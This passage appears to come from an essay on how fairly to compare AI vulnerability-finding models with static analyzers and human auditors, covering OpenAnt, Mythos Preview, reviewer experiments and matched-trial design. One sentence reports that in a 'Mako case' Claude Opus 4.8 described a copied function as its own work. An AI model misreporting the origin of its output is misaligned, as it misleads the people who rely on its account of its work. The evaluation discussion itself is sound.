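The whole search cost $1,461. The last stage matters most because a program's behavior is stronger evidence than a model's explanation. That stage reproduced 76% of the 190 findings that reached it. Some of the rest may be real but need a more complicated setup to reproduce.

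A successful test is still weaker evidence than confirmation by the software's developers. A model writes both the test and the environment the program runs in, so it could create conditions that no real user would have. Korda and Evron call the results "independent validation", but the models that found the flaws and those that tested them come from the same family. The reproduced findings are also unevenly distributed across projects. Two workflow automation tools, Flowise and n8n, account for 113 of the 144, and OpenSSL for one.

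The number of flaws that OpenAnt missed is unknown. The reachability filter alone removed 97% of OpenSSL's functions, along with any flaws in code that it wrongly judged unreachable. Korda and Evron didn't run a conventional analyzer on the same projects, so OpenAnt's results don't show that it beats one.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

The model and the static analyzer should examine the same code and look for the same flaws. A model that receives only the flawed file has less to search than an analyzer that scans the whole project. Leaving out the kinds of flaw that a tool doesn't support makes the tool look better than it is. For IRIS, only 24 of 65 CVEs were usable.

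Analyzers also need rules suited to the project. Pellew and Raza ran all their scanners with default settings, as many people do, but CodeQL's jump from 3 leaks to 28 shows how much a default setup can miss. The people who adjust the rules must not see the test flaws, because a rule written to catch a particular test flaw is equivalent to a memorized answer. Even a list of a project's memory functions can reveal information about the test flaws if its makers chose the entries by looking at known leaks.

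Comparing detection rates makes most sense at equal review effort. For example, testers could count the real flaws among each tool's 50 highest-ranked reports. This would stop a tool from winning simply by reporting more, and would show whether it puts its best findings first.

Unlike an analyzer, which normally gives the same answer every time, a model may give different answers when it scans the same code again. Li, Jiang and colleagues ran each model-based system once to save money, although every model in HoF-Bench found more flaws with repeated scans. A comparison should report both the average result per run and the combined result of several runs, including the false alarms from every run.

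## Comparison with human auditors

Human reviewers also miss vulnerabilities and raise false alarms. A model that finds 60% of the flaws in some code may be better or worse than the person who would otherwise review it. Most of the controlled evidence on human reviewers comes from ordinary software developers, and professional security auditors may do much better.

### Developers reviewing planted flaws

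In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations. Of the reviewers, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers wrote the code themselves so that no reviewer would already know it.

Each person got one of two versions. One contained an SQL injection flaw, and the other failed to reject negative numbers, which users could exploit. The researchers didn't mention security at first. Later they said that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let people who had missed it look again:

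| Flaw | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

The paper reports that developers were seven times more likely to find the SQL injection, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share who found it at first was about three times as large.

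Both flaws come from failing to check input, and reviewers could see everything they needed in the code. The main difference was that SQL injection is better known. Many who found it said it was common or they had seen it before, and one called it "literally school example". Familiarity with past flaws therefore helps people, as it may help a model.

A second experiment tested whether people find more flaws when asked to look for them. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More: Supporting Developers in Vulnerability Detection during Code Review*, gave 150 people 160 lines of Java code for registering users. The code had two flaws. An error message copied sensitive user data into a log, and the program protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

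| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems made a large difference, but the checklists had no clear effect. Models are usually asked about vulnerabilities when they are tested, so the fairest human comparison is with the reviewers who were also asked to look for security problems.

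Two security engineers tried the task before the experiment, and each found both flaws. This suggests professional auditors would do better than most developers, but two people are too few to estimate how much better.

Every reviewer in these two experiments got flawed code, so the results don't show how often people would flag a repaired version. An earlier experiment, which Braz and colleagues cite, gives some evidence about false alarms. Thirty hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist. Some people may flag more code than others, much like models with a directional bias.

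These detection rates are not a good benchmark for current models. The participants in both later experiments were volunteers who earned a $5 donation to charity for finishing, so they had less reason than a paid auditor to be thorough. The test materials are also public, and a recent model may have been trained on them.

### The five-hour estimate

Comparisons with humans at reproducing vulnerabilities usually rely on estimates of how long people take. CyberGym (Wang and colleagues) cites a 2018 study by Mu and others for the estimate that experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from public reports. It adds that reproduction takes significantly longer without a usable input that triggers the flaw.

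CyberGym's main task doesn't supply such an input, so in that respect it is harder than some of the work the estimate is based on. But it does supply a working build of the old version of the program, which a human expert may spend much of the five hours producing.

The estimate also doesn't show how many of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws an expert could reproduce. If a model reproduces 83% of them, we can't tell whether experts with five hours for each would reproduce more or fewer. We could compare them only if experts attempted at least a sample of the same tasks.

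### Evidence from companies that use the models

It is hard to find any trial from 2025 or 2026 that tested people and recent models on the same CVEs or the same unseen code. The closest substitutes are the opinions of organizations that use both people and models.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collects several comparisons with human auditors. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new classes of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorized attacks on one's own systems) in under three weeks. Anthropic reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview and considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

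These companies know their own code and can judge the reports well. But they got early access to the model by taking part in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and they don't describe a trial in which people searched the same code with the same budget. Epoch AI points out that the project included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Some of the rise in discoveries may therefore reflect more spending on the search rather than the model's greater skill at it.

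Examples of old flaws found by a model also give a biased comparison, because they leave out the flaws that people would find and the model would miss. Carlini and colleagues write that everyone who had reviewed the relevant FFmpeg code missed the 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found, which shows that the model can find things people overlook. CVE datasets have the opposite bias because they contain only flaws already found. People and their existing tools would collectively score close to 100% on them, although no single auditor would.

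### The 198 reports

Anthropic's most precise comparison between Mythos Preview and human experts is of their severity ratings. In the 198 reports that Carlini and colleagues describe, security contractors gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

The model's own review filtered out minor problems, and Anthropic then sent the contractors the most severe flaws rather than a random sample. If nearly all of those flaws were high-severity, a model could get most of the ratings right by always answering "high". The model's rating may also have influenced the contractors if they saw it first.

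Even perfect agreement would show only that the model judges severity as experts do. The contractors graded reports, so the agreement figure doesn't show how many flaws they would have found in the same code. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two contractors would agree with each other.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthor David Lie objected instead that agreement on severity doesn't show how often the model flags safe code. They wrote that nobody could tell whether Anthropic's examples were representative without knowing the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output.

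Carlini and colleagues' original post partly addresses this for memory errors, because sanitizers can confirm them automatically. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced 112 bug reports for Firefox, all of them correct. But sanitizers can't confirm many other flaws, such as a missing permission check.

Anthropic has since published the 94.2% confirmation rate for reviewed findings. It calls this a "true positive rate", which usually means the detection rate, but the figure measures precision. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure also includes real bugs that developers are unlikely to fix.

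This answers only part of Schneier and Lie's objection, because most candidates remained unreviewed. Precision could be anywhere from 16%, if all of those were wrong, to 99%, if all were right. Neither extreme is likely, but reviewing selected findings can't narrow the range much by itself.

Later figures also make the 89% agreement on severity look too high. By May, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 flaws that the model rated high or critical, but they rated only 1,094 of them (69%) high or critical themselves, so exact agreement on these flaws was at most 69%.

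Software developers disagreed with Claude even more often. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with the developers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the developers rated 51.3% that way. Developers may know better than outside reviewers how people use their software, but they may also have an interest in lower ratings.

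Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also questions Anthropic's precision figure because its public list had more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence because fixes take time and a withdrawn entry isn't necessarily a false alarm. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it replaces it with an edited version.

### Memory, tools and repeated attempts

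Contamination affects people too. An experienced auditor would probably recognize the code behind Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL that made international news. Researchers can ask auditors whether they recognize the code, though people may forget where they learned something. A model's answer would be less reliable. In the Mako case, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 described a copied function as its own work.

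Deciding where to look is also much of an auditor's job, but models are often given just one function. Recent agents do choose which code to examine. In Carlini and colleagues' searches, the model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then started with the most promising ones.

An auditor can normally build a program, run it and look up unfamiliar functions. A model that must answer from a short extract is at a disadvantage, so its low score may be a poor guide to how well it would do under an auditor's normal working conditions. It would be equally unfair to compare an agent that can run the program with a person who can only read a printed function.

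The largest difference is that a model can repeat the same search cheaply. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the fair figure is the cost of the whole search, just under $20,000. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* also reports that the number of findings and their severity rankings differed by up to 30% between runs.

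Repeated reviews would help people as well. In the first Braz experiment, 21% of reviewers found the unchecked number without being warned. With five independent reviewers, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 70%. Comparing the best of many model runs with a single reviewer therefore exaggerates the model's advantage, unless the comparison takes cost into account.

### What a matched trial would need

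A fair trial would need several professional auditors, because individuals differ so much. It would also have to specify whether they may use AI. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), for instance, studies people patching vulnerabilities with a language model's help, so it addresses a different question from whether a person or a model does better alone.

Both sides would need the same budget, but equal time and equal money can give different results. A thousand copies of a model can work at once, so equal time would favor the model if spending were unlimited. With equal money, the $20,000 limit for the OpenBSD search would pay for 100 hours of an auditor's work at an assumed $200 an hour. The organizers should set the number of model runs in advance, count the findings from all of them, and include the cost of checking false alarms.

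The auditors and the model should get the same instructions, documents and tools, including a working copy of the program. Neither should have internet access if that could lead them to a fix.

The code should be new to both the model and the auditors. Public CVEs don't guarantee this, even if they are newer than the model's training data, because an auditor may have read about them. Private code with an internal record of past flaws, such as Teamscale's, would be better if the auditors come from outside the company. Including some repaired versions would show how often the model and the auditors each flag code that no longer has the recorded flaw.

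The result could also depend on the choice of software. Schneier and Lie expect Mythos to do worst on software unlike its training data, such as medical devices and industrial control systems. Specialists in those fields might beat a model that outperforms them on a web browser, so a trial on one kind of software wouldn't settle the question.

Finally, the judges shouldn't know who wrote each report. AI reports are often much longer than human ones, so besides removing names, someone may need to put all the reports into the same short format. The judges would also have to investigate findings that match no known flaw and count the real ones for both sides. They could then add these to the flaws the company had recorded and calculate what share of the total each side found, though the total would still leave out any flaw that neither side nor the company had found.
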